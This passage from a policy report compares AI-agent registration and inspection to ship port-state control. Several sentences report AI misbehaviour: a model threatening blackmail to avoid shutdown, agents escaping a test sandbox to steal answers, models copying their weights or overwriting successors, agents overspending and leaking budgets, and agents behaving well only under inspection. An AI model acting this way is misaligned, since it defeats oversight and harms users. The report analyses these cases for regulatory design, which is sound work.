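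The main objection is that governments can abuse this kind of power. In 2013 the US Justice Department launched Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other legal businesses that officials disliked. The department ended the operation in 2017 after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate businesses. Critics say the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, did something similar when it later sent banks letters urging them to hold off on serving cryptocurrency firms.

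A business that loses its bank account this way has little chance to defend itself. Officials have not accused it of an offence, so it has no charge to answer in court. The bank may not explain its decision, and other banks may have received the same warning.

Broughel replies that the problem with Operation Choke Point was its target, not its technique. Officials worked through banks because no law would have let them act against the businesses directly. The companies an untethered agent depends on may be the only parties the law can reach. Broughel would allow enforcement through those companies if the rule is public, has a basis in law and targets conduct that nobody defends.

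This is a good test, and the French ticket example would pass it. EU law defines the conduct, a trader can read the rule in advance, and a payment company that refused the trader could cite it.

Cowen and Pearson's own proposal does less well because it would have providers refuse any unregistered agent, whether or not it had done anything wrong. A hobbyist's harmless agent would be "presumptively unlawful", and a registered agent could still cause damage until somebody caught it. Governments usually punish people for lacking a licence only when the activity is clearly dangerous, such as driving. This is a reason to require registration of AI agents only for risky activities, such as moving other people's money.

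Cowen and Pearson admit that an agent can avoid the companies that check by using private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency. The rules would then mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Broughel answers that every regulation has this problem, and that the rules should be judged by whether they improve behaviour at the margin.

That is fair for ordinary misconduct, and it was true of substandard ships. It is less reassuring if the worst harm comes from a few agents whose deployers have prepared to do without these services, as shadow fleet operators did without European ports.

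### Private gatekeepers and small deployers

A public rule restrains officials, but it does not stop a company from refusing agents for its own reasons. Amazon may have genuine security concerns about shopping agents, but it also has a commercial interest in how its customers shop, and an agent can compare prices elsewhere and ignore advertisements. The appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

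The problem is worse if a few companies decide for everyone else. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. They acknowledge that a public list of trusted agents would raise the question of who controls entry to it. Broughel notes that a handful of email providers handle most inboxes and have learned to block spam. Most people are glad of this, but a small organisation whose messages are wrongly marked as spam may struggle to find anyone who will correct the mistake.

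Small deployers are also the easiest customers to refuse. Suppose a cloud company earns $60 a year from a student who runs an agent, and checking the student properly would cost $100. The company would lose money by doing the check, but could be liable for whatever the agent does if it skipped it. If the law punishes companies for serving bad agents but never for turning away good ones, the company has good business reasons to refuse the student. It would check a large firm that spends $1 million a year, and would probably help that firm with the forms.

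Legislators could reduce this effect by making providers liable only if they skipped a required check or ignored clear evidence of harm. They could also exempt low-risk agents. A shipowner can appeal against a detention to an authority outside the port, a safeguard that private companies mostly don't offer. A deployer who loses a bank account or a server could have a similar right, at least where there are few other providers.

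## What registering and inspecting an AI agent would involve

A payment company that wants to refuse bad agents must know which agent it is dealing with, who is responsible for it and how it is likely to behave. A port inspector learns the same things about a ship from its number, papers and inspection record. Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, proposed a similar system for AI agents in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*.

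### When a victim has nobody to sue

Some legal scholars want to make AI agents legal persons, but Rajagopalan thinks this is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols, rivers and waqfs (Islamic endowments). Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Making it a person would give someone it harmed a defendant to name in a lawsuit, but no representative, no assets and no way of stopping the agent.

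The paper divides deployments into three classes. In the first, one firm builds and runs the agent, as OpenAI did with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate, but a victim can identify both. In the third, nobody can identify either of them.

Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines against each class and finds that all five fail in the third, because there is no responsible party. The reason is clear from what each doctrine normally requires:

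- Agency law makes a principal answer for what an agent does on the principal's behalf, so the victim must show who the principal was.
- Products liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. If strangers have altered a downloaded model, the victim may be unable to show whose work was defective.
- Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the harm its operations typically cause, which presupposes a business.
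- Negligence depends on whether somebody took reasonable care, and a court cannot judge the care of an unknown person.
- Strict liability spares the victim from proving carelessness, but the victim still needs a defendant.

A California law in force since January 2026 has the same limit. As Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm on its own, but the victim still has to find one of those people.

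Cowen and Pearson describe several ways agents can end up in the third class in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. Some people release agents on purpose. A deployer may die, disappear, or turn out to be an empty shell company. Agents can also start other agents, in a chain so long that nobody can trace the last one to the person who started the first.

Cowen and Pearson also include agents from a country such as North Korea, where foreign courts cannot reach the deployer. Here the victim may know exactly who the deployer is. With a regulatory haven, this problem is more likely than an unidentified deployer. A French court could use a register to find out who runs an agent, but could not use it to make a deployer in an uncooperative country pay. France would need the deployer to post money in advance, or a way to refuse the agent.

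### Six layers and the stateless agent

Rajagopalan's alternative to personhood draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Its six layers correspond fairly closely to parts of the maritime system.

| Layer | What it would do for an AI agent | Nearest equivalent for a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Record who answers for the agent | The flag state's register |
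| Identification | Show the agent's identifier when it acts | IMO number and name |
| Verification | Let others check that the identifier is genuine | An inspector's query to the flag state |
| Financial responsibility | Make sure there is money for victims | Oil-spill insurance |
| Lifecycle traceability | Keep one record as the agent changes | Inspection records under one IMO number |
| Suspension | Stop the agent from acting | Detention |

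Rajagopalan, quoted by Cowen and Pearson, says an agent should disclose its identifier to the sites it visits and the businesses it deals with, so that a court can later trace what it did. Before the agent may hold a wallet or make payments, the responsible party should show financial backing in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do.

An AI agent's identity would be harder to verify than a ship's because the agent's identifier isn't tied to a physical object. A ship's registered identity consists of its IMO number, name, radio number, call sign and physical characteristics, according to *One Ship and Three Identities* (Opinio Juris, 2026). An inspector who doubts one of these can check it against the others and against the hull itself.

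Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent like a stateless ship, so providers could refuse it without showing that it had done any harm. The paper's claim that "statelessness itself triggers enforcement" overstates the law of the sea. Spanish forces, for example, let the tanker *Soufia 1* sail on after confirming that it had no flag.

The rule for agents needs less legal support, though, because a payment company that declines a customer doesn't seize anything. Most companies can already turn away unidentified customers. A public rule would give them a shared reason to do so, but if it only permits refusal, they could still keep the customer. Making these companies liable, as Cowen and Pearson suggest, would give them a strong reason to refuse.

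Under the system proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the registry would reject any agent whose ownership was unclear. If a deployer disappeared after registering an agent, the agent would keep its authority only until its credential expired or it missed a required check-in. After that, every participating service would refuse it. This design is sensible because it works even if nobody notices that the deployer has gone. An agent's credential could last as little as a day, compared with up to five years for a ship's safety certificate.

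People who sell their names are harder to deal with. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recommends that natural persons keep control of AI-run companies, with at least one identifiable human in real control of each. But Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human. *The Responsibility Anchor* (Mingdong He, 2026) calls this kind of failure "nominal responsibility". A victim who finds the front man can recover little from him if he has no savings.

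### Counting agents

An inspector would find AI agents harder to count than ships at a quay. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined case from 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because the user's home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

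The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18. The technology does not determine which, because an agent is essentially a short program that repeatedly calls a language model. Cowen and Pearson point out that one program can call several models, and several programs can call the same model with different instructions and memories.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification tells AI agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the system that made the decision. They propose to do both with an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run:

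1. The human owner gives the company's digital certificate to a managing AI.
2. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AIs.
3. A contract or payment counts as the company's act only if it carries the certificate.
4. A victim can claim against the company's assets. The certificate also leads to the owner, who may be liable if the owner could reasonably have prevented the harm.

This would work well for thin identification, at least among companies that use it honestly. It would also make counting copies unnecessary, since 18 copies acting under one certificate would all be identified as the same company.

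The case for thick identification is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a managing AI will guard the certificate and share control only with AIs that have the same goals. They expect companies that choose badly to lose their resources and fail. They expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and to avoid harming people because damages would cost them resources.

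However, a badly run company could do a lot of damage before it failed. Competition also favours profitable companies, whether or not they obey the law, unless courts catch enough offenders. Cowen and Pearson also raise the "incidence problem", that a penalty on the company may not affect whatever made the decision. An AI could act without its certificate to avoid leaving a record, or leak the key so that a signature no longer identified anyone.

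An AI could also operate through many companies at once. According to Cowen and Pearson, Arbel and colleagues argue that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries because doing so would disrupt its business. Splitting up would probably disrupt an AI less, since it has no office staff to reorganise and can file registration forms continuously. Markovic describes Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of thousands of AI-run companies in the Marshall Islands. When a regulator pursues one company, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold those assets.

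Splitting a business into many companies also defeats ordinary capital rules. If the law requires €1 million of capital for a business of a certain size, the owner can divide it into 100 equal companies with €10,000 each. The total is still €1 million, but if one company's agent causes a €500,000 loss, the victims can claim only €10,000. In an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank proposes combining the liability of all companies under common control. Any register of AI-run companies would probably need this rule, though the registrar would have to know who controls them.

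Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three levels:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal form with some legal protections, to persuade deployers to join.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money that victims can claim, and an agreed way of settling disputes.

Werbach expects the register to produce the information insurers need, so it could sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they are probably right about the deployers who matter most here. Limited liability would attract many ordinary businesses, but a deployer who plans to disappear does not need it. Offering it could also repeat a weakness of open ship registers, which have to please the owners they are supposed to supervise. Werbach's safeguard is that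 courts could set limited liability aside when a deployer abuses it.

### Capital in place of a hull

Under maritime law, a creditor can sue a ship, have it arrested and get paid from its sale, even if the owner is bankrupt, abroad or unknown. Registering AI agents would not give their victims this remedy, because an agent has no resale value and its deployer can abandon the program and keep a copy.

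Posted capital could replace the ship as the asset that authorities can seize. Cowen and Pearson examine this idea for untethered agents, more as a thought experiment than a recommendation. They conclude that capital would influence an agent's behaviour only if the agent has a lasting identity, so that the one that pays is the one that misbehaved; the agent values money; and a legal system can find and seize the money.

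Agents would probably value money, since they need it to buy computing power. Setting the size of their deposit is difficult, however. The economist Steven Shavell showed that liability deters people only up to the value of what they own. Cowen and Pearson compare liability beyond that point to telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million, which may change the child's behaviour no more than $10,000 would. But if regulators require too large a deposit, agents may go where none is required. Paradoxically, an untethered agent would also have to earn its deposit outside the system before it could join.

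Insurance might solve this problem, as it does for drivers, who rarely have enough money to pay for a pile-up. An insurer would also have a reason to study the agent carefully. But premiums reflect risk only if the agent's claims history stays attached to it, and an agent, unlike a driver, might return under a new identity after an accident.

Cowen and Pearson admit that the scheme would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". They expect a fine to discourage such an agent from taking an unsafe shortcut, much as a speeding ticket deters a driver. Capital might also steady an agent in situations its training did not cover. They do not expect capital to restrain a malicious agent, and they worry that putting a price on bad behaviour could make agents more mercenary.

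The case for requiring a bond is stronger for compensation than for deterrence. A bond pays the victim even if the agent doesn't care about money, and a regulator can check that the money is there. Money cannot undo some harms, such as the publication of somebody's psychiatric records. But when the deployer is known and based in a lax jurisdiction, a bond held in the victim's own country would solve much of the collection problem that privacy authorities faced after fining Clearview AI.

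### The phone agent's papers

A hypothetical case shows how registration and inspection might work together. A company in the Marshall Islands runs an agent that buys mobile phones for French customers. Each customer sets a maximum price, and the agent compares shops, negotiates and pays. France has adopted Rajagopalan's six layers for agents that spend other people's money, and French payment companies may serve these agents only if they are registered. A French inspector examines the agent after several complaints about overspending.

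The inspector starts with the agent's documents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an "agent profile" that could hold them. It would list the models inside the agent, the evaluations they have undergone, the firm that provides the agent, the person or company it acts for, and what it has permission to do. The phone agent's profile lists a well-known model, a spending limit set by each customer, and a €50,000 bond at a French bank.

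A ship inspector could compare the certificate with the ship itself. The phone agent's deployer could show the inspector one set of instructions and run another, or change them soon after the inspection. If the model runs on another company's machines, that company might update it without telling the deployer. The registry could store a digital fingerprint of the program and instructions, which would reveal any change to those files but not whether the change matters. The deployer cannot fingerprint a hosted model's weights without having the weights, so the inspector would need the host to confirm which version had been running.

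The inspector next links the agent to its deployer. Under the proposal from Hadfield and colleagues, shops would see only a pseudonymous identifier, somewhat like a number plate, and a separate registry would hold the deployer's name. The inspector asks the registry and gets the names of the Marshall Islands company and its human owner.

The phone agent starts a sub-agent for each shop and pays another company's agent to check prices. Ships also use outside contractors, but they do not create new crew members as they operate. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to follow agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Under a simpler rule that would cover many cases, every sub-agent the deployer's software starts would act under the deployer's registration, and the price-checking agent would need its own.

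### The behavioural test

The inspector then gives the agent a shopping task. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* summarises a study of agents searching online for the best price on a mobile phone, which suggests two failures to check for. In about 10 per cent of cases, the agents paid far more than the user's maximum, rising towards 20 per cent when the budget was mid-range. They also routinely told the seller the user's private budget limit, despite instructions not to.

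A few purchases would not be enough. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p on each purchase, and the purchases are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n purchases is:

P(no violation) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 10 per cent of an agent's purchases, an inspector who makes ten test purchases has about a 35 per cent chance of missing it. Making thirty reduces that chance to about 4 per cent. If the fault occurs in only 1 per cent of purchases, the inspector needs about 300 tests to have a similar chance of catching it.

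An agent is easier to inspect than a ship in this respect. The inspector can run 300 copies of it at once against imitation shops, at little cost and without interrupting its real work, whereas no inspector can test a ship in 300 storms. If the agent exceeds the customer's maximum in 24 of the 300 purchases (8 per cent) and often tells the seller what the maximum is, the inspector records two serious defects.

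If the agent makes 5,000 real purchases a month and overspends by an average of €60 in 8 per cent of them, its customers lose €24,000 a month. The €50,000 bond would cover about two months of losses, so the inspector has good reason to act quickly.

### When a passed test means less

Suppose instead that the agent had made all 300 purchases without a fault. The formula would then support a low failure rate, but only for purchases like those in the test. A fire pump that works in Rotterdam will probably work the next day in Antwerp, because conditions are similar and being inspected doesn't change how the pump works. But an agent may act differently in a real shop than in a test, because it responds to everything in its input, including signs that a shop is an imitation.

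A model's behaviour can also depend on the options a test leaves it. In a 2025 test that Cowen and Pearson discuss, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. It did this only after the testers had removed its preferred, peaceful option of pleading its case by email. Critics doubt that such staged scenarios predict how agents behave in ordinary use, and the same doubt applies to an agent that behaves well in an imitation shop.

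Agents can also cheat on the test, and an examiner who looks only at the score could miss it. In July, according to Cowen and Pearson, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and stole the answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The deployer may also be dishonest, and could program the agent to behave well whenever it detects the inspectors' accounts. Inspectors can best counter this by using ordinary-looking customer accounts to buy phones from real shops at unannounced times. Payment companies could also compare what customers authorised with what the agent spent. These checks test the running service, so they remain useful after the deployer changes the software, but they cannot reveal a rare failure that has not happened yet.

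### Suspension, correction and return

The inspector suspends the phone agent, so the registry marks its identifier as suspended and French payment companies stop accepting its payments. Suspension is a much weaker measure than detention.

Maritime lawyers are already discussing an intermediate case, the uncrewed ship. *The Arrest News 49* (2025) warns that there may be nobody on board to cooperate with the arresting officers, that the controls may be locked or encrypted, and that the operator may be in another country. It suggests that ports may need override systems. A port can still tie up an uncrewed ship, but the phone agent's deployer can start another copy in Brazil while the first is still suspended.

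A suspension should therefore cover the deployer's whole service, including its copies, sub-agents and sister companies, rather than one identifier. It may have to go further. A broken fire pump on one ship is weak evidence about the pumps on another owner's ships, but many deployers build agents on the same model. If the model causes the overspending, unrelated agents could have the same defect. In that case, the inspector should warn the model's developer and test some of those agents, as a car regulator does before a recall.

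Zucca's abstract goes further, arguing that a shared defect can cause losses everywhere at once. This undermines insurance, because insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. Zucca wants developers to be liable for harm from defects in their models and to hold capital to pay for it. Since the developer is often a large firm in a country with working courts, this would also give people harmed by agents deployed from a haven somebody they could sue.

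The length of the suspension can also affect whether an agent cooperates. In *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog, the law professor Wulf Kaal considers an agent that has earned a good reputation. Accepting a temporary pause may serve the agent's goals better than resisting if it can keep its record and resume work afterward. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens that incentive and can reverse it. The same reasoning applies more obviously to the phone agent's deployer, who will cooperate more readily if the business can reopen.

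The deployer corrects the overspending by putting each customer's maximum into the payment token, so that the bank declines any higher price. This is a better fix than giving the model new instructions, because it works even if the agent keeps trying to overspend. The inspector can also confirm it with the bank, without trusting the deployer. The deployer keeps customers' exact budgets out of the part of the software that talks to sellers, to stop the agent from revealing them.

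Both repairs limit what the agent can do or know. Inspectors can check such limits almost as confidently as they can check a fire door, so they should prefer these repairs wherever possible to promises that the model will behave differently.

Before the agent returns to work, the inspector runs 300 new test purchases, since the deployer could have adjusted the software to pass the old ones. The test covers the whole service, because fixing one fault can cause another. The agent keeps its old identifier, with the suspension on its record. A ship is still the same ship after repairs, but if the deployer had replaced the agent's model, the old identifier would cover a largely different system.

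### Who could inspect

Finding qualified inspectors is the hardest part of this example. The EU's AI Office is already short of staff, and few national authorities have people who could test an agent properly. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have more of the necessary skills and already test developers' models.

Tests of AI models can produce findings that reflect badly on the developers. Cowen and Pearson write that in late 2024 Apollo Research tested how models reacted to the prospect of being replaced. Some models occasionally tried to overwrite their successor or copy their own weights to new servers.

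But a private evaluator has no equivalent of a port inspector's right to board a ship. It needs the developer's cooperation to see much more than an ordinary customer can, and the developer could refuse. Testing the developer's model may also miss the phone agent's faults, since those may come from the agent's instructions and permissions. A deployer in a haven has no reason to let an evaluator inspect the agent.

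Inspecting both models and agents would be useful. Private evaluators could examine the models that many agents share. Public inspectors, or private inspectors working for them, could examine particular agents at payment companies and other access points. Shipping divides the work similarly between the classification societies that survey ships and the port inspectors who check the results.

Shipping also shows the risk of letting the customer choose the surveyor. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield discusses regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators and companies buy their services. If the phone agent's deployer could choose its certifier, it might choose the most lenient one, so the government would have to keep checking the certifiers.

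Regulators could rank certifiers by how many of the agents they approved inspectors later suspend, much as the Paris MoU ranks the organisations that certify ships. This could work if inspectors agreed on what counts as a serious defect and tested some approved agents at random. Hadfield and colleagues suggest another source of evidence, the "model deployment card", in which AI companies would report regularly on how their models behave in use. A certifier whose approved agents caused many reported incidents would deserve a closer look.

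The statistics would need changing, however, because the Paris MoU's formula treats detentions as largely independent events, which is reasonable for different ships. If a certifier approved 200 agents, 150 of them built on one model, and missed a single flaw in that model, it could have 150 suspensions, a rate of 75 per cent. A rival with ten suspensions for ten unrelated flaws would look far better, although its work might be worse. Regulators should therefore count the separate flaws a certifier missed as well as the suspended agents, and consider whether a competent test could have found those flaws.

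## How many must take part, and what a new identity must cost

Inspection gives a deployer a reason to follow a standard only if losing access would cost the deployer more than it saves by ignoring the standard. That cost depends on how much of the deployer's business passes through companies that would refuse its agent, and on how cheaply it could come back under another name.

### A simple model of deterrence

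The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A deployer saves s dollars a month by ignoring a standard, and inspectors catch it with probability q each month. If they do, the participating access points refuse its agent for T months. The deployer's monthly income is v dollars, and a share a of it passes through those access points.

The deployer can wait until the exclusion ends, which costs it a × v × T in lost income, or pay k to return under a new identity. It will choose the cheaper option, so the cost of exclusion, L, is the smaller of the two:

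L = min(avT, k)

Exclusion deters the deployer if the expected monthly loss is greater than the monthly saving:

qL > s

Suppose an agent earns $20,000 a month, 90 per cent of it through participating access points. Its deployer saves $2,000 a month by leaving out a required safeguard. Inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching the omission each month, and exclusion lasts three months. Waiting out the exclusion would cost the deployer 0.9 × $20,000 × 3 = $54,000.

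| Case | Cost of exclusion (L) | Expected monthly loss (qL) | Monthly saving (s) | Does exclusion deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity sticks | $54,000 | $5,400 | $2,000 | Yes |
| A new identity costs $500 | $500 | $50 | $2,000 | No |
| The identity sticks, but only 20 per cent of income passes through participating access points | $12,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 | No |

Dividing both sides of the condition by q gives the amount that exclusion must cost:

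L > s / q = $2,000 / 0.1 = $20,000

Inspectors would catch this deployer about once every ten months, and by then it would have saved about $20,000. Exclusion has to cost more than that. Since L is the smaller of two amounts, both must pass the threshold:

- A new identity must cost more than $20,000 (k > $20,000).
- More than a third of the agent's income must pass through participating access points, because a × $20,000 × 3 has to exceed $20,000.

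Inspections cannot deter a deployer, however frequent they are, if a new identity costs less than the deployer saves in a month. Even if inspectors caught this deployer every month, it would spend $500 a month on new identities to save $2,000.

A ship's owner faces a much higher k, because the IMO number stays with the hull and an honest new one requires another ship.

A permanent number deters only owners who want to keep the ship, and some can afford to abandon it. According to *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, some operators who fished illegally for Patagonian toothfish in the Southern Ocean in the late 1990s abandoned the vessels that authorities caught and bought others, because a single voyage could earn more than the ship had cost.

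Some deployers of AI agents also have a high k even without a register. A well-known company such as OpenAI would lose its customers and its reputation if it started again under a new identity. The ticket agent's deployer has no reputation to lose and could form another company for a few hundred dollars.

### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community whose members can change their names for free. In each round, pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other loses one. Everyone can see the past behaviour attached to each name, and newcomers replace a fraction α of the players after every round.

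When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players punish anybody who cheated in the previous round. But if changing names is free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Established players can discourage this by treating all newcomers badly for a while, which makes an old name with a good record worth keeping. Honest newcomers suffer too, since nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

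Friedman and Resnick proved that a large community cannot do much better than this if players sometimes make mistakes, or if a few of them are malicious. The best average score per round is close to:

1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10 per cent of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95 points instead of 1. If 20 per cent leave, it is about 0.89. The prisoner's dilemma only roughly resembles buying phones or tickets, so these percentages don't carry over to AI agents, but the reasoning does. It suggests that a register with cheap identities will have to restrict newcomers or let offenders return.

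In the earlier example, suppose participating companies let a newly registered agent do only half its normal business for its first three months. The deployer would lose $9,000 of its usual $18,000 a month, or $27,000 in total, so a new identity would cost $27,500 including the $500 fee. This is enough to deter the deployer. But an honest start-up with the same business would also lose $27,000, and many start-ups could not survive that.

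An entry fee is simpler, but Friedman and Resnick show that a single fee can keep poorer participants out and still be too small to deter the richest. The deterrence model has the same problem. A flat fee of just over $20,000 deters the deployer in the example, but it would be ten months' income for a deployer a tenth of the size, which earns $2,000 a month. A deployer ten times the size saves $20,000 a month by breaking the rule, so deterring it would take a fee above $200,000.

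A bond that grows with the amount the agent is allowed to spend avoids some of this, and honest deployers get it back. Somebody has to decide when a participant forfeits the money, however. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds only in a note because they thought internet users would distrust such an authority, but a system of public inspection already has one.

### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them at most one identifier per setting, such as a group of support forums. Anyone can still take part under an ordinary name, but others will treat that name with suspicion.

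The intermediary doesn't have to know which identifier belongs to whom. The paper compares the method to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant encloses a letter containing the new identifier and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that the applicant has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. A blind signature does the same with encryption keys.

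This would suit AI agents quite well, because a payment company could refuse a suspended deployer without learning its name. Victims would still need the name to claim compensation.

The identifier must also belong to a human being, since a deployer can easily form more companies. Even then, if a front man charges $5,000 to register in the deployer's place, a new identity costs only that much, well below the $20,000 threshold. A haven that issued identity documents carelessly could lower the cost further.

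### What the model leaves out

The model uses lost income, but a deployer's actual loss is the lost profit. If half the income would have gone on computing and other costs that stop during the exclusion, the loss in the example falls from $54,000 to $27,000. That would still be enough, but the share of income that must pass through participating access points rises from one third to two thirds.

It also assumes that inspectors never exclude an honest deployer by mistake. If they do so with a monthly probability e, following the standard reduces the risk only from q to e, and the condition becomes:

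(q − e)L > s

If the deployer faces a 7 per cent chance of wrongful exclusion each month, breaking the standard in the example adds only 0.03 × $54,000 = $1,620 to its expected loss. That is less than the $2,000 it keeps by breaking the standard, so it does better to break it. Accurate tests and quick appeals therefore improve deterrence as well as fairness.

The model does not include harm to other people. The condition for deterring a deployer that saves $2,000 would be the same even if the deployer caused $2 million in damage.

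The most serious omission is deployers who do not seek profit. A vandal or an intelligence service may earn nothing from an agent, so there is no income to take away. Someone who plans to commit one large fraud and disappear does not care about the next three months either. Friedman and Resnick allow for players who enjoy making others suffer, and note that one such player can ruin an arrangement that depends on everyone behaving well. A company can still refuse to let such a deployer's agent make a payment or open an account, but only if it recognises the agent at the time.

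### Which countries provide the coverage

The share a differs from one deployer to another, so which countries take part matters more than how many. Suppose a deployer earns 40 per cent of its income in the EU, 30 per cent in the United States and the rest elsewhere. If it can't switch to a new identity and the other numbers stay the same, access points in the EU alone would pass the one-third threshold. But if the deployer can replace a quarter of its lost European sales with sales elsewhere, the effective share falls to 30 per cent, which is below the threshold, and Europe would need American companies to take part too.

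A small group can partly make up for low coverage with longer exclusions. Lengthening exclusion from three months to a year lowers the threshold from a third to a twelfth. This works only if a new identity is expensive, because a longer exclusion gives the deployer more reason to buy one.

Wider participation raises both a and q if it also brings more inspections. If half as many access points take part, a falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and q from 0.1 to 0.05. The expected loss then falls to a quarter, from $5,400 a month to $1,350, and exclusion no longer deters. A group of states may therefore achieve very little until it reaches a certain size, which makes it harder to persuade the first members to pay for inspectors.

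### How fourteen states could begin

The Paris MoU could start with only 14 countries partly because maritime authorities signed it themselves, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. Each authority used powers it already had in its own ports, so a member that did its share badly weakened the system without stopping the others.

Geography also helped, because many of Europe's main ports were in member countries and an owner who wanted to carry goods to the region could hardly avoid all of them. In the model, *a* was therefore high for those ships from the start.

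Under a non-binding agreement, a member that inspects too few ships breaks no treaty. The EU addressed this weakness in the 1990s by making port inspection a legal duty for its own member states. By then the authorities had more than a decade of practice, which probably made the duty easier to accept.

Other regions copied the arrangement, with encouragement from the IMO:

- Latin America in 1992
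- Asia and the Pacific in 1993
- the Caribbean in 1996
- the Mediterranean in 1997
- the Indian Ocean in 1998
- West and Central Africa in 1999
- the Black Sea in 2000
- the Gulf in 2004

A region without inspections had some reason to follow Europe's example, since ships that could no longer trade profitably in Europe might come to its ports instead. But copying the agreement did not make the regions equally strict. Even within the Tokyo MOU, Chinese and Vietnamese detention rates differ.

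Regulators of AI agents could quickly set up an agreement like the Paris MoU, under which consumer, financial and cybersecurity authorities would share records of bad agents and use their existing powers against them. They would have much more trouble deciding which rules to enforce, because they have no equivalent of the seven conventions that the Paris MoU had to enforce in 1982. At first, the agreement could cover only conduct that most members already forbid, such as spending a customer's money without permission or breaking into a computer.

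### What happened when fishing ports joined a treaty

Fishing states instead chose a binding treaty, concluded in 2009 under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The Port State Measures Agreement targets illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. A foreign fishing vessel must report its catch and ask permission to enter a member's port. The member can inspect the vessel, refuse it entry or stop it from landing its fish.

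The treaty needed 25 ratifications and took effect only on 5 June 2016, according to FAO's *10th Anniversary of the PSMA* (2026). The Paris MoU had needed about six months to take effect. But the treaty has since gained far more members. In September 2026 it had 86 parties, counting the EU as one, and covered almost three quarters of coastal states, according to Maritimafrica. China, the world's largest producer of wild-caught fish, was the 108th state to join, according to Eco-Business' *Boost for the global fight against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing*.

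As more states joined, the remaining lenient ports became harder to reach. Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports* describes a 2025 study that used satellite data on large vessels fishing on the high seas. Between 2016 and 2021, the average distance to a port outside the treaty nearly doubled, and so did the share of the estimated catch that vessels landed in member countries. Much of the increase in that share may reflect ports joining the treaty while the same vessels kept using them. The increase in distance is better evidence, because extra days at sea raise any vessel's fuel and wage costs.

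High-risk vessels still tend to visit port states with weak rules or enforcement, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026). The report scores port states from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on 16 indicators, including corruption and visits by vessels on lists of illegal fishers. The global average fell from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25 in 2023, but ports in Asia and the Near East remained most at risk.

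The Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaign for the treaty, see the decline as a sign that the treaty is working. The decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because membership of the treaty is one of the 16 indicators. A state can therefore lower its score by joining, even if it has not yet turned away any vessels.

Vessels also found a way round the treaty inside member countries, by taking the port state's own flag. The treaty's rules on entry apply to vessels "not entitled to fly" that flag, according to the text published by the UK government. Another article calls for equally effective measures against domestic vessels but does not require the same inspections. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions reports that port visits to member countries by vessels that had changed flag rose by 30 per cent after the treaty took effect. Domestic ports' share of the estimated catch rose from 31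 to 46 per cent between 2016 and 2021.

Some of those vessels may have changed flag for other reasons, such as a sale. But the rules do have a gap, and deployers of AI agents could exploit a similar one more easily. If France inspected only agents from foreign companies, a deployer in the Marshall Islands could avoid inspection by forming a French subsidiary in a few days. To prevent this, France would have to apply the same checks to domestic agents.

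### Whether strict ports lose business

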